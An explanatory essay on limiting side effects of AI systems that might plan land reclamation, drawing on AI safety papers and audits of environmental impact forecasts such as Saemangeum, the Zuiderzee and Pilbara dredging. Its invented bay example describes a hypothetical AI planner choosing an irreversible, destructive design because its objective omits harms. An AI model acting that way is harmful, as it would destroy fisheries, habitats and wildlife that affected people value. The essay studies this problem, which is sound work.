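# Side-effect limits for AI systems that plan and run large, irreversible construction projects

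## Land reclamation, environmental assessment and AI planners

Land reclamation creates new land from sea, tidal flats or lakes. Coastal cities do it to gain room for housing, ports and airports, and low-lying countries have done it for centuries to gain fields. The work is hard to undo, because nobody is likely to dig out a mudflat once it lies under several meters of sand with streets on top. Software already helps to schedule dredging and steer the machines, and a future AI system might be given the whole task, from choosing the design to placing the last load of sand. It would then be difficult to limit the damage the system does to everything its instructions leave out.

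### Two ways of making land

Filling raises the seabed above the water. Contractors first remove or strengthen any soft mud that would sink under the load, and they build a retaining edge of rock or concrete. Dredgers then bring the sand. A trailing suction hopper dredger drags a pipe along the seabed away from the site, sucks sand into its hold and unloads it at the site. A cutter suction dredger loosens harder ground with a rotating head and sends the material ashore through a pipeline. The fill has to settle before it can support heavy buildings.

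Rasmalé is the largest reclamation project the Maldives has carried out. In *Maldives' largest reclamation project nears end, 200 hectares left*, Ganic (2026) reported in November that 800 of the planned 1,009 hectares were above water, on 11 sites, less than three years after the project's inauguration. One of the dredgers there can carry 46,000 cubic meters of sand at once.

The other method is to close off water with a dike and drain it. Builders run the dike across the mouth of a bay or around a shallow area, working inward until only a gap remains, where the tide runs fast and the work is hardest. They then close the gap and pump out the water inside. The result is a polder, land that usually lies below sea level and stays dry only as long as the pumps run. In 1932 the Dutch closed off the Zuiderzee, a large inlet of the North Sea, and then drained parts of it one after another.

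Filling a site buries whatever lives there, leaves a pit where the sand came from and stirs up fine sediment that can drift onto reefs or seagrass. A closing dike needs far less material per hectare gained, but it stops the tide in the whole enclosed area, including the parts that never become land. Filling proceeds hectare by hectare, so stopping midway spares the rest of the site, whereas much of the harm from a dike comes when the last gap closes.

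### The environmental impact assessment

Before a government approves a project of this kind, the law usually requires an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study that forecasts the project's environmental effects. The United States introduced the requirement for major federal projects with its National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, and most countries now have a similar requirement. The details vary by country, but the steps follow much the same order.

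An environmental assessment starts with screening, in which the authority decides whether the project needs a full assessment, often based on its size or how close it is to a protected site. Scoping then determines which effects the study will cover, over what area and for how many years, and which alternative designs it will compare. Next, specialists survey existing conditions. In a bay, they measure currents, water quality and sediment, and count fish, birds and bottom-dwelling animals, preferably over several seasons, because a count in June would miss birds that arrive in October.

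Prediction is the core of the study. Engineers model how water and silt will move around the new land, and biologists use the results to predict the effects on animals and plants. The developer then proposes mitigation, meaning measures to avoid or reduce the harm, or to make up for it elsewhere. Examples include installing a screen to contain silt, pausing work during the spawning season, and creating a new marsh further along the coast. The authority weighs the study and the public's comments, then refuses the project, approves it, or approves it with conditions. In many legal systems, it must consider the predicted damage but may still accept it.

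Monitoring follows, during construction and sometimes for years after. This step is especially important here because it can turn a forecast into an auditable prediction, one precise enough and monitored well enough for someone to compare it with the outcome. If someone counts the birds, the results can show whether a forecast of "a fall of no more than 10 percent in the winter count by the fifth year" was wrong, whereas almost any outcome would fit a forecast of "some disturbance to feeding birds".

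### What an objective leaves out

An optimizer is a system that searches many possible plans for the one that scores best on a stated objective, which is a rule that assigns a number to each plan. Route-finding software, for example, compares roads by travel time and returns the fastest. A feature of the world that never affects the score cannot affect the choice. If the rule counts only travel time, the software ranks a route past a school at closing time above a quieter road that takes ten seconds longer.

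A small invented example shows the same thing. An AI planner must create land in a bay and has three designs to choose from. Net benefit is the value of the new land minus the cost of making it, in arbitrary units.

| Design | What the builders do | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | Close the bay with a dike and drain it | 10 |
| B | Fill separate cells and leave the tidal channel open | 8 |
| C | Build an island offshore | 6 |
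| None | Nothing | 0 |

The planner picks A, by a margin of 2. Suppose that closing the bay under A would destroy a fishery and the feeding grounds of migrating birds, and that the people affected would value the loss at 3 units more than the loss from B. Counting these losses would make B the better design. The planner still picks A, without any hostility or arithmetic error, because its score omits the losses and so gives it no reason to protect the fishery or the birds. It would pick A even if the loss were 3,000 units, or if A's advantage in the score were only a hundredth of a unit.

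Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the standard statement of the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. More generally, they write, an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may give no weight to the others, so the system may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain in the task. They call such disruptions negative side effects. In the case of the bay, a side effect is a change that results from pursuing an objective but is not part of what the objective asks for.

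Amodei and colleagues note that penalizing a robot for breaking a vase works only because someone thought of that harm, and that listing every similar object in the room may not be feasible. They also give a reason to expect unlisted changes to be bad on average: the present state of the world may already reflect what people want. That seems right for most inhabited bays. Fishing harbors, drainage outlets and shipping channels are placed to suit the current tides, so a random change to the tides is far more likely to disrupt them than to improve them.

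Some irreversible changes, though, are necessary to the job. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes these from avoidable ones. A robot crossing a room can avoid breaking a vase by taking slightly longer to walk around it, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. In the bay, burying the seabed directly under the new land is like breaking the eggs, while losing the tide everywhere else is like breaking the vase, because the planner can avoid that loss by choosing B, which still provides land, and giving up 2 units. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a rule against all irreversible change would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted one. In the bay, such a rule would probably leave the planner with the option that scores 0. They propose instead to subtract a penalty for impact from the score, which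 requires a formula for the size of an impact and a choice of what to compare the result with.

Human developers also leave things out. The accounts of a company that sells building plots don't include damage to somebody else's fishery, which economists call a negative externality. Amodei and colleagues say that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding these externalities. Environmental impact assessment is the main legal means of bringing such omissions to decision-makers' attention, and scoping is the stage at which people try to list everything a project might damage. An effect left out at scoping is not surveyed or forecast, much as a variable missing from an objective is given no weight. The record of past reclamation projects is therefore useful evidence about AI planners, because it contains decades of attempts by specialists with legal duties and real budgets to list and predict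 what a construction plan would damage.

A human design team may draw up a handful of layouts and leave out some destructive ones from habit or professional caution, while an optimizer might score a hundred thousand. If some layouts score slightly better by giving up a great deal of something the score leaves out, a wider search is more likely to find them and rank them first. The closing dike is one example. It costs little because a short wall encloses the whole bay, and enclosing the bay is also what causes the harm.

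### What AI does in these projects now

As of December 2026, no AI system is publicly known to be in charge of a large reclamation project. People choose the site and the design and sign the contracts. AI does narrower work, some routine and much still being tested. Language models have also begun to help draft environmental assessments, which mainly affects who signs them.

Choosing and scheduling dredging work is the use closest to the planner in the example. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which keeps American shipping channels deep enough for traffic, spends about $1.5 billion a year on dredging across hundreds of projects. *Using optimization strategies to prioritize and schedule dredging operations* (Coleman, 2022) describes two optimization models that the Corps' researchers built, one to select projects and one to schedule the fleet. MarineLink later put the possible savings at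 up to $100 million a year. Both models plan the overall program, not the dredging itself. "This is not about how to dredge," the research engineer Ned Mitchell said in Dredging Today's *Using optimization strategies to prioritize dredging operations*. The existence of the models doesn't establish that they are in routine use. The Corps' *Smarter Not Harder* describes their benefits in the future tense, saying they "will allow" managers to minimize the cost of moving dredgers and crews to a site while accounting for environmental work windows.

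Those windows are the periods when dredging may take place without, for example, disturbing a spawning season. In the scheduling problem, they are constraints that a plan must satisfy. Mitchell (2022), in *Research Applications for Improving Navigation*, counted thousands of them, covering dozens of species and added gradually over decades. Doyle (2026), writing in *Modernizing Dredging Procurement* as head of the American dredging contractors' association, complains that guidelines have become mandatory windows in some districts, and asks the Corps to reconsider those that lack current evidence while keeping legitimate protections. Whatever the merits of relaxing a window, a scheduler that minimizes mobilization cost would treat every day this frees as available for dredging, because the window was the only part of its problem that represented the fish.

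Automation is well established on dredgers. According to Parkin (2023), *Automation advances in dredging*, newer dredgers automatically control processes including pumping, positioning and the swing speed of the cutter head. The International Maritime Organization distinguishes four degrees of ship autonomy, from automated support for a crew on board to a ship that makes its own decisions. Parkin thought the fourth degree was a distant prospect for dredging, but ships have since moved some way toward it. CGTN (2025) reported on two new Chinese dredgers, the *Tongjun* and the *Junguang*, each with a hold of 35,000 cubic meters. According to the Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government site, one crew member can handle all navigation and dredging on them. Yicai Global's *China Unveils Asia’s Most Powerful Dredgers* describes them as capable of unmanned operation under standard conditions.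 China Daily reported that the *Junguang* went into service in Guangzhou on May 15, 2026. Owners may not use the ships' full automation in day-to-day work.

The qualifier "standard conditions" is important because, as Parkin warned, automated equipment that meets something unexpected keeps performing its task until someone stops it. He gave coral reefs and gas pipes as examples of places where human intervention can be vital. This is the omitted-variable problem again, in a single machine. The German research project described in DLR's *AMISIA* is further from use. It aims to design and test a harbor dredger at three levels of automation, the highest with nobody on board but with constant human monitoring.

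Driverless machines have made more progress on land. At the Naruse Dam in northern Japan, bulldozers and dump trucks follow a computer's instructions, monitored from a control room, and stop by themselves when they detect a person or an obstacle. The Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture's *A4CSEL* puts the planned number of machines at 20 to 30. Singapore is at an earlier stage. AsiaOne's *Look, no operator* (2026) reported in September on the country's first pilot of such equipment, in which machines stay within a virtual boundary and remote staff step in when something goes wrong. If the pilot succeeds, the state developer JTC intends to use the machines on suitable projects among at least 800 hectares of earthworks planned over five years. The boundary is a sensible precaution, but it only limits where machines work and doesn't address whether the work should happen.

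Construction management is the newest of these uses, and the evidence for it is largely plans and estimates. In *AtkinsRéalis-Arup joint venture to use AI on Hong Kong contracts*, Quirke (2026) reported in August that the engineering firm Arup will use an AI agent to help manage the construction program of a new commercial center. Firms have a clear commercial reason to go further. In *Suffolk, MIT detail where AI can shave costs and schedules in construction*, Thibault (2026) summarized an estimate by the American builder Suffolk and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that six uses of AI together could cut project costs by 17 to 20 percent and schedules by 22 to 25 percent. Cost and time are also the easiest quantities to write into an objective.

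Amodei and colleagues consider systems that only make recommendations relatively limited in the harm they can do, compared with systems that control machinery directly. The difference is smaller for large construction projects. A self-driving bulldozer will build whichever design it is given, so most of the damage depends on which plan people adopt. If they accept an AI planner's recommendation without much scrutiny, the planner has in effect chosen the plan before construction begins.

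## How accurate environmental predictions have been

A planner has to score a design before anyone builds it, so any penalty on side effects depends on a forecast of them. Environmental assessments have contained such forecasts since the 1970s, but people rarely go back to check them. *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, an archived proposal for research on American transport projects, describes "limited or no information" on the accuracy of forecasts made under the National Environmental Policy Act. *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up*, by Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues, describes a long tradition of academic audits, done as research outside the legal process and each using a different method. The percentages that auditors report are therefore hard to compare, and an average across them would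 mean little.

### What the audits found

In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) tried to compare 865 predictions from 28 UK projects with planning permission with what happened, using site visits, interviews and documents. They could audit 488 of the predictions. They judged 383 of these, almost four in five, accurate or nearly accurate, and 105 inaccurate.

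The other 377 predictions could not be checked, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or ambiguous, or the outcome depended on timing. The share of all the predictions that were right is therefore somewhere between 44 percent, if all 377 were wrong, and 88 percent, if all were right. The unchecked predictions probably don't resemble the checked ones. Noise at a site boundary, for example, is easy to forecast and measure, while changes in what an estuary's fish eat are hard to forecast and hard to measure.

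Vague wording can also make forecasts look accurate. An American audit published in 1987 covered 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements. Few of the forecasts were wrong, and even fewer impacts had gone unforeseen. But only 30 percent of the impacts came close to their forecasts without qualification, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was so vague. Before an optimizer can subtract "some disturbance" from a score, someone has to turn the phrase into a number, and the audit provides no evidence for that number.

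Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian predictions covered only forecasts that contained numbers. Accuracy was defined as the smaller of the predicted and actual values divided by the larger, so a forecast that was wrong by a factor of two scored 50 percent, whether it was too high or too low. The average was 44 percent, which means a typical forecast was off by a factor of about two. Where the impact was worse than forecast, the average fell to 33 percent, the score a forecast gets when the actual impact is three times as large as predicted.

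An error of that size would change the decision in the invented bay. Before subtracting harm, the closing dike (A) scores 10 and the separate cells (B) score 8, but A does 3 units more harm. If the assessors forecast only 1 unit of extra harm, A wins by 9 to 8, when B should win by 8 to 7.

The general audit closest to land reclamation covers artificial waterways in Western Australia. Bailey, Hobbs and Saunders (1992), in *Environmental auditing*, checked whether developers had met their conditions, whether predictions were accurate and how well the assessment procedure had worked overall. They found the results on compliance and accuracy encouraging, but they could not follow up many predictions because monitoring data were lacking.

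Missing monitoring data has also limited later audits. At Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in southwest England, auditors working in 2018 and 2019 counted a numerical forecast as accurate if the outcome fell within 10 percent of it. Forecasts for employment, transport and community services were largely accurate over the first two and a half years of main construction, though incoming workers concentrated in one town more than the developer had expected. The auditors could not judge the overall accuracy of forecasts for environmental health and the natural environment, because the public monitoring information was patchy or absent. There were monitoring groups for traffic and housing but none for the environment.

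Forecasts of benefits can also be wrong. In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) audited three coal mines in the critical habitat of endangered caribou in British Columbia. Only 59 percent of the forecast employment and 34 percent of the forecast corporate tax revenue materialized. Three mines are a small sample, but decision-makers had weighed these forecast benefits against the harm. Suppose that design A's net benefit of 10 consists of land worth 30 minus construction costs of 20. If the land turns out to be worth 59 percent of the forecast, or 17.7, the project loses 2.3 units even before environmental damage is counted. A planner that accepted the developer's estimate of the benefits would therefore choose badly even if it measured environmental damage perfectly.

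### Impacts that nobody looked for

Wood and colleagues found only six unpredicted impacts across the 28 projects they studied. EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, likewise describes unidentified impacts as rare, and over- and underprediction as common. Taken alone, these findings suggest that designers of an AI planner could list nearly everything it needs to protect, and would only need to improve its estimates of the size of each effect.

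Monitoring programs mostly measure the effects that the assessment predicted. A developer who expects silt to harm a seagrass bed will measure the cloudiness of the water and the extent of the seagrass. If the new land also changes the currents in the next inlet and the crabs there disappear, no instrument will record it, and an auditor who reads the monitoring reports will find nothing wrong. Professional guidance tends to reinforce this pattern. In *Guidance for Implementing the Impact Assessment Follow-up International Best Practice Principles*, Morrison-Saunders and Arts (2024) recommend indicators that reflect the program's stated objectives and are proportionate to the impacts and risks it has identified. They also ask practitioners to consider unanticipated impacts, although known risks are much easier to budget for.

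The number six therefore depends heavily on the chance of noticing an impact that nobody had forecast. Six discoveries would suggest about 12 such impacts if that chance was one in two, and about 60 if it was one in ten. Nobody knows the real figure. Site visits and interviews give auditors some chance of hearing about surprises, though mostly quick, conspicuous ones such as a bad smell or a blocked road. Auditors would probably miss a slow decline several kilometers away. They can also miss surprises when a statement uses broad headings. If it lists "marine ecology" among the things a project may affect, an auditor may class almost any later loss at sea as predicted, even if the assessors did not foresee how it would happen.

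People on site can sometimes make up for a poor forecast. In six Western Australian projects, managers responded to many impacts whether or not the assessment had predicted them accurately, or considered them at all. But they had to notice the impact first, and it had to be one they could still do something about. Either condition may not hold once a mudflat has been buried under sand.

Surveying some of the species and places where the assessment forecasts no change would partly fix this. It would cost more, and most of the surveys would find nothing, but they would test forecasts of "no effect", which now mostly go unchecked. The surveys would matter even more if developers trained AI planners on past monitoring records, because a system trained on those records could not distinguish a harmless effect from an unmeasured one.

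### Coral losses that did not happen

The best-documented case of predictions overstating harm comes from the Pilbara, on the coast of northwestern Australia. From 2003 to 2010, the authorities approved 12 capital dredging projects there, which create new channels and harbor basins instead of maintaining old ones. Together they involved about 70 million cubic meters of material. *Environmental monitoring programs on recent capital dredging projects in the Pilbara (2003–10)* (Hanley, 2011) reviewed the approvals and the monitoring when seven projects were complete and three were under way. The other two never went ahead. The predicted coral losses had not occurred at any of the completed projects.

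Assessors forecast coral loss in three steps. They estimate how much fine sediment the dredger will release, then use a model of the currents to work out where the plume will drift and how dense it will be at each reef. Finally, they apply a threshold, a concentration of suspended sediment above which they expect a given share of the coral to die. Hanley found errors in the second and third steps. The plume models often made the affected area unrealistically large, but the gross overestimates came from the thresholds. If the threshold is too low, assessors will predict too much coral death even when they forecast the plume perfectly. Cautious assumptions at each step also multiply. Assessors who double the sediment released, the share that reaches the reef and the coral's sensitivity may predict eight times the likely loss.

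Later measurements show how far a visible plume can extend beyond the area where sediment buries coral. *Sediment deposition and coral smothering* (Jones, Fisher and Bessell-Browne, 2019) used data from 530 days of dredging at Barrow Island, off the Pilbara coast, where contractors removed 7.6 million cubic meters of material. Divers had tagged more than 500 corals between 0.2 and 25 kilometers from the dredging and photographed them about every two weeks, while instruments recorded light and sediment at the same sites. Jones and colleagues calculated the distance at which each effect had declined by 90 percent.

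| Effect of the dredging | Distance at which 90 percent had faded |
|---|---|
| Suspended sediment and loss of light | 20 km |
| Sediment settling out of the water | 14 km |
| More silt and clay in the seabed | 4.6 km |
| Corals smothered by sediment they could not shed | 3 to 3.3 km |

If the outermost and innermost effects covered areas of the same shape, the outer area would be around 40 times as large as the inner one. Treating the whole plume as a zone of smothered coral would overstate the smothered area by that factor. Sediment collected in the hollows of flat and bumpy colonies but never smothered the branching ones. Some smothered tissue died, but bleached patches regained their color within weeks where currents removed the sediment. The measurements aren't a full audit, because corals can also suffer from lack of light, which reached much further than smothering did.

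According to Hanley, overprediction leads to more expensive monitoring, larger packages of offsets (payments or works that compensate for expected damage), health and safety problems, and less useful monitoring studies. For example, a study designed to detect heavy losses over a wide area will have many of its sites where nothing happens. WAMSI's *Dredging Science*, a page from the Western Australian Marine Science Institution, values the monitoring data from four big dredging projects at hundreds of millions of dollars, though how much of that spending came from exaggerated forecasts is unknown. Woodside, Chevron and BHP also paid $9.5 million in offsets toward a $19 million dredging research program, and that money went into improving later forecasts.

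A planner can also lose value when assessors overestimate harm. If closing the invented bay would do only 1 unit of extra harm but the assessors forecast 3, the planner picks B and gives up 1 unit of value. The opposite mistake lost the same amount but would be far harder to reverse, because the city would have to reopen a drained and inhabited bay, whereas a city that built B could still close the channel later. Developers who have lost value to several false alarms also have a reason to discount the next warning, which may be right, and this further harm is difficult to measure.

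Hanley worked for an engineering consultancy and was technical director of the marine monitoring program for Gorgon, the gas project behind the Barrow Island dredging. Companies in that business stand to gain from lighter conditions, so his complaint that conditions had become more onerous warrants some caution. His finding on the corals is stronger because it relies on monitoring reports that others can check. It is also more plausible because smothering at Barrow Island extended only a short distance.

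He also found no breach of the permitted levels of impact, but this is weak evidence that the predictions were accurate. The authorities had based those levels on the predictions, and a developer can easily stay within a limit based on an exaggerated forecast. In the Pilbara, compliance was complete even though the coral predictions were wrong. *Review of validity of EIA predictions and recommendations*, a closing report on a Hong Kong project, nevertheless treats compliance with environmental standards as evidence that the predictions were accurate.

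Assessments in the region don't always exaggerate harm, either. According to RenewEconomy, the campaign group ACF says that greenhouse gas emissions from Chevron's Gorgon project have exceeded even the worst case in the company's impact statement. The project's carbon capture system has performed well below plan, but the group argues that this doesn't account for all of the excess. A planner therefore couldn't correct for bias by cutting every forecast of harm by the same percentage.

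### Tides, sand and eelgrass after the closing of the Zuiderzee

Physical forecasts can be much more accurate than this, even for a change with no precedent. When the Dutch decided to close off the Zuiderzee with a dike, they feared that storms would push the water higher along the coast outside it, in the shallow Wadden Sea. Estimates of how much they would need to raise the existing sea defenses ranged from 15 centimeters to 4 meters, according to Leiden University. In 1918 the government appointed a committee under the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Hendrik Lorentz to work out the answer.

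Engineers of the time relied on rules drawn from experience, and nobody had experience of a closure on this scale. Lorentz started from the equations of motion instead. He treated the Wadden Sea as a network of channels and applied two principles to each. One is that water doesn't disappear, so the level in a stretch of channel rises when more water enters than leaves:

b × ∂h/∂t = −∂s/∂x

Here b is the width of the channel, h the height of the water, s the flow in cubic meters per second, t time and x the distance along the channel. The other principle is that the slope of the water surface, the friction of the bed and the wind speed up or slow down the flow.

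Friction made the tides hard to calculate because it grows with the square of the current's speed, which rules out an exact solution. Lorentz replaced it with friction proportional to speed, chosen to take the same energy out of the water over a full tide. For a current v that peaks at V, this means replacing |v|v with (8/3π)Vv, or about 0.85Vv. His assistants could then calculate by hand the tides with and without the dike, and subtract to find the dike's effect.

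The committee could check the method in several ways before the Afsluitdijk was finished. Muller (2022) recounts in *Lorentz en zijn berekening van de Afsluitdijk* that the method gave satisfactory results for the Bristol Channel, the Gulf of Suez and the Madura Strait, and reproduced a storm of 1894. In 1924, builders closed a smaller channel beside the island of Wieringen. The committee had calculated a rise of 30 to 35 centimeters at the village of Westerland, and the measured rise was 32 centimeters.

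For the main closure, the committee forecast that the tidal range, the difference between high and low water, would grow from 105 to 165 centimeters. It also expected faster currents through the inlets between the islands, even though the dike would cut off most of the basin behind them. Vroom, Elias and colleagues, in *Assessment of the Effects of the Zuider Sea Closure on the Hydrodynamics*, report that these predictions proved correct. Doekes (1985), in *Invloed van de afsluiting van de Zuiderzee op het getij*, a study for the Dutch water authority, calls them fairly accurate. The storm forecasts were less accurate in some places, where Muller puts the later underestimates at 20 to 25 centimeters. Even so, the committee had narrowed a range of nearly 4 meters to an error that dike builders could allow for.

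The tidal forecast was accurate, but Vroom and colleagues write that nobody had sufficiently predicted the large changes in the shoals and channels of the seabed, and that the western Wadden Sea was still adjusting some 80 years after the Zuiderzee was closed off. At the Texel inlet, the volume of water passing in and out with each tide increased. By the usual rule, the bank of sand on the seaward side of the inlet should then have grown, but it shrank because the basins near the dike were drawing sand in. The tidal forecast could be accurate without predicting these changes because, as Doekes found, most of the increase in tidal range came immediately from blocking the connection to the Zuiderzee, and the slow changes in the seabed played a minor part.

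Living things are even harder to forecast. Lorentz could test his equations in the Gulf of Suez because the same physical laws govern water there, but a sediment threshold that holds for one coral may be wrong for a neighboring coral. In the invented bay, a planner could therefore put some trust in its forecast of the tides under design A. The weakest part of its forecast is how fish and birds would respond to those tides, and the 3 units of harm depend on that response.

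The loss of eelgrass, an underwater meadow plant, from the Dutch Wadden Sea shows how uncertain such effects can remain even afterward. Eelgrass once covered between 65 and 150 square kilometers there, but less than 1 square kilometer was left by the time *Reintroduction of eelgrass (Zostera marina) in the Dutch Wadden Sea* was published in 1996. The government had asked the committee about water levels and waves, so this loss can't be counted as an error in its predictions. Stronger tides and currents from the closure are one presumed cause. The other is a wasting disease that destroyed eelgrass across much of the North Atlantic in the same decade, as Jaksic, Smits and colleagues (2024) note. Because the closure and the disease happened at about the same time, comparing the meadows before and after the closure can't show how much of the loss the dike caused.

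## What assessments of reclamation projects missed, and why

South Korea closed off the Saemangeum tidal flats with a sea wall in April 2006. Volunteers had started counting the birds there earlier that month, so there is much better evidence of the wall's effect on wildlife than there is for the Dutch eelgrass. Most of the birds did not move to other flats nearby, although the ministry behind the project had said they would.

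### Saemangeum and the fear of a second Lake Sihwa

The Mangyeong and Dongjin rivers used to cross a wide tidal flat at Saemangeum before reaching the Yellow Sea. The government planned a 33-kilometer wall around 401 square kilometers of flats and shallow water. About 283 square kilometers would become land, officially for farming, and 118 would become a freshwater reservoir.

The Saemangeum project owed more to politics than to any study. A 21-month feasibility study concluded in December 1987 that the scheme would bring no economic benefit, and ministers recommended a much smaller one (Koh, Ryu and Khim, 2010, *The Saemangeum*). In the last weeks of that year's presidential campaign, the eventual winner promised to build the full scheme anyway. The environmental assessment also dates from 1987 (Ryu, Nam and colleagues, 2014, *The Saemangeum tidal flat*), and the government issued the permit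 in 1991. Koh and colleagues attribute the later conflict mainly to the lack of a reliable assessment before work began. The forecasts that people argued over, and later tested, were made when much of the wall was already standing.

Lake Sihwa shaped the argument over Saemangeum. The government had closed off Sihwa, another Korean bay, to make a freshwater lake, and by 1996 it was badly polluted. Saemangeum's reservoir would collect water from two cities and a district of intensive livestock farms, so people had good reason to expect the same there. Much of the official debate was about how much phosphate the reservoir would contain in 2012 and whether farmers could irrigate with it. The state corporation building the seawall submitted a revised water-quality model in December 1998, but the environment ministry still found the plan deficient the following April.

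In May 1999 the government suspended the work and asked 30 experts to review the environmental impact, water quality and economics. After 14 months they had not agreed. Ryu and colleagues report a vote of 18 to 9 in favor of continuing. Koh and colleagues report that two-thirds of the members represented supporters of the project, and that members worked separately without first agreeing on methods. The economics were also disputed. The government valued farmland at 3.4 times as much as the natural flat, but it assumed a rice price six times the international one.

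The prime minister let the project go ahead in May 2001, on the condition that the area near the cleaner Dongjin be developed first. Development near the Mangyeong would depend on monitoring results. This was a reasonable precaution against another Sihwa, because the government could still change its plans for half the site if the water turned foul. But it didn't protect the birds, which depended on the tide, because the same decision required the builders to finish the whole wall. Lawsuits delayed the work but didn't stop it.

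Ryu and colleagues write that research concerns also seemed to shift toward pollution as the wall advanced, much as they had at Sihwa. But life on the mudflats was already changing. The researchers compared surveys from 1988, before construction, with those from 2003 to 2005, when more than 80 percent of the wall was in place. Communities on the upper flats had changed relatively little. On the middle and lower flats, particularly near finished sections of the wall, the mix of species was different, and the change was clearer among animals than among microscopic algae.

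### Where the shorebirds went

Birds migrating between Australia or New Zealand and the Arctic stopped at Saemangeum to refuel. In 2003 the agriculture ministry, which was in charge of the project, published a defense of it online. The ministry wrote that snipes and plovers "easily move their habitat" to Gomso Bay, the Geum Estuary or other flats 5 to 20 kilometers away, which it said totaled 239,000 hectares. This forecast can be checked because it specifies where the birds should turn up.

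Two conservation groups, Birds Korea and the Australasian Wader Studies Group, set out to check it. Their teams used telescopes to count birds at Saemangeum and both of the named neighbors in April and May of three successive years (Moores, Rogers and colleagues, 2008, *The 2006-2008 Saemangeum Shorebird Monitoring Program Report*). They worked around the highest tides, when water covers the flats and the birds crowd onto a few roosts. Teams counted different roosts at the same time to avoid counting a flock twice, and repeated the counts because species pass through at different times.

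| Peak count, April and May | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shorebirds at Saemangeum | 176,955 | 68,743 | 46,018 |
| All shorebirds at the three sites together | 244,349 | 148,929 | 144,950 |
| Great knots at the three sites | 116,126 | 83,403 | 26,429 |
| Spoon-billed sandpipers at the three sites | 35 | 37 | 11 |

By this measure, Saemangeum lost about 131,000 birds in two years, and the three sites together lost about 100,000. A later paper, *Reclamation of tidal flats and shorebird declines in Saemangeum and elsewhere* (Moores, Rogers and colleagues, 2016), puts the combined loss at 130,000, so the scale of the loss is more certain than the exact figure. By 2014, fewer than 5,000 shorebirds were stopping at Saemangeum in spring.

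The wall almost certainly caused the fall at Saemangeum itself. The highest tides there used to rise and fall by about 7 meters. In spring 2007 the range was often about 25 centimeters, and on most tides 90 to 95 percent of the former flat stayed either dry or under water. Shellfish died in huge numbers. The first count probably understates the loss, because the nearly finished wall had already weakened the tides by April 2006.

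Moores and colleagues also tested in several ways whether the birds had moved. The neighboring sites gained about 40,000 birds. Dunlins, which also feed in freshwater wetlands, increased in the Geum Estuary as they declined at Saemangeum, so many of them had probably moved. The forecast was therefore partly right, but these gains accounted for less than a third of the missing birds.

The next test was whether the missing birds had moved elsewhere in the country. In May 2008 teams visited 11 other important sites that ornithologists had surveyed at the same time of year in 1998. If the birds had gone there, the totals should have risen, but they fell from about 131,000 to 112,000, even though the 2008 teams were larger and probably overlooked fewer birds. The count of great knots fell from about 34,000 to 18,000. The ten-year gap weakens this test because reclamation had also shrunk some of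 these sites, so earlier losses could have hidden an influx from Saemangeum.

The last test used the great knot's habits. These birds return to the same non-breeding grounds each year, so a bird that has merely found a new stopover in Asia should still arrive in Australia. Researchers had put colored flags on the legs of some great knots in northwestern Australia. From the share of flagged birds in the Korean flocks, Moores and colleagues estimated that 23.9 percent of the great knots at the three sites came from there. The rest is arithmetic:

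- Great knots missing from the Korean sites: 116,126 − 26,429, or about 90,000
- Expected shortfall in northwestern Australia: 23.9 percent of these, or about 21,500
- Shortfall counted there by December 2007: 17,803, or 83 percent of the expected number

They concluded that these birds had presumably died. If 83 percent of all the missing great knots had died, the loss would be about 75,000 birds, or 20 percent of the species.

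The timing of the two declines matches less well than the totals. The Australian count dropped sharply between November 2005 and November 2006 and then stayed low, whereas most of the Korean decline came between the springs of 2007 and 2008. The first year's decline in Korea, about 33,000 birds, would explain a shortfall of only about 8,000 in Australia. Something else may therefore have killed some of the Australian birds, so the 20 percent is a rough estimate.

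The people who counted the birds opposed the project, so their methods deserve a close look. They announced the counts in advance and published data as they went, often within days, and the later paper appeared in a scientific journal. In that paper, Moores and colleagues found no evidence that most of the displaced birds of any species had successfully relocated within South Korea. They thought deaths were the more likely explanation because other studies had found that survival fell in the same years. Some species coped better than others, and counts up to 2013 suggest that bar-tailed godwits did move to the coast of the Geum Estuary.

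The ministry's forecast treated every hectare of mud as equivalent. Great knots feed almost only on tidal flats, and mainly on small shellfish. A flat with too few of those shellfish is of little use to them, and one with plenty probably has birds on it already. The forecast also relied on the Geum Estuary, which might not have remained available. When the ministry pointed to the estuary in 2003, the government still had a plan to reclaim much of it, which it dropped only in 2006.

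An assumption of this kind could easily change the decision in the invented bay, where closing the bay (design A) scores 10 before harm and building separate cells (design B) scores 8. Suppose that 2 of A's 3 extra units of harm are losses of birds and 1 is the fishery. If the assessors assume that 90 percent of the birds will relocate, the extra harm is 1.2 units and A scores 8.8, more than B. If only 30 percent relocate, roughly the share around Saemangeum, the extra harm is 2.4 units and A scores 7.6, less than B. A scores higher only if more than half of the birds find somewhere else to feed, and nobody can observe whether they do until the wall is closed.

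### The dolphins beside Hong Kong's third runway

Hong Kong's airport reclaimed 650 hectares of sea for its third runway, in waters where Chinese white dolphins feed and travel between richer feeding areas. The project's environmental assessment, *Expansion of Hong Kong International Airport into a Three-Runway System* (2014), proposed a new marine park nearby. The assessment estimated that Hong Kong waters had about 60 dolphins in 2012, after a decade of decline, out of about 2,500 in the wider Pearl River Estuary.

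The assessors rated the loss of habitat as permanent and irreversible, and its impact on Hong Kong's dolphins as high before mitigation. They expected most of the disturbance from construction, including changes in the dolphins' numbers and distribution, to be temporary and reversible. The park of about 2,400 hectares and a smaller extension of the restricted waters around the airport "would be expected to compensate for the impacts of the project". None of these statements includes a target number of dolphins or a year for reaching it.

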